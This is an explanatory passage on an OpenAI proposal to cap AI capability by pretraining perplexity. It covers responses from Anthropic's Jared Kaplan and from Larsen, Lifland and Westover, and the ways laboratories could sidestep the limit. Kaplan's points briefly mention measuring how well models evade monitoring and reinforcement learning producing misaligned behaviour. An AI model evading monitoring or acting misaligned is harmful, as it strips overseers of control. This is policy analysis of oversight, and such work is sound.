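The proposal lacks most of what would make it enforceable. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that it doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Outside inspection may become easier. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announces a plan to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and proposes measuring how well people oversee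 its agents.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity as a shared measure of ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and a lower number is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements a few days earlier.

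Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity would be a poor limit by itself, because it doesn't count what models learn later from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on a general measure of capability (137, compared with 149), so a perplexity limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

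Kaplan also argued that laboratories could easily make their models' perplexity look worse without weakening the models, and that the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He also wanted to track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that laboratories could keep discovering better training methods during the delay such a limit created, even though they couldn't use the methods fully. When the limit rose or somebody broke it, the laboratories could apply everything they had learned and catch up very quickly. A spy or a leak could also pass the methods to someone outside the agreement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still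 think the proposal would help, but they would prefer it to restrict progress in training methods too.

A perplexity limit also applies to each model separately, so it doesn't restrict how many copies a laboratory runs or how it organises them. If decomposition can produce abilities that no single copy has, laboratories could use it to continue alignment research below the limit, but a careless one could also combine permitted models into a dangerous system. An agreement meant to give decomposed safety work more time would therefore have to require tests of whole teams of agents as well as individual models.
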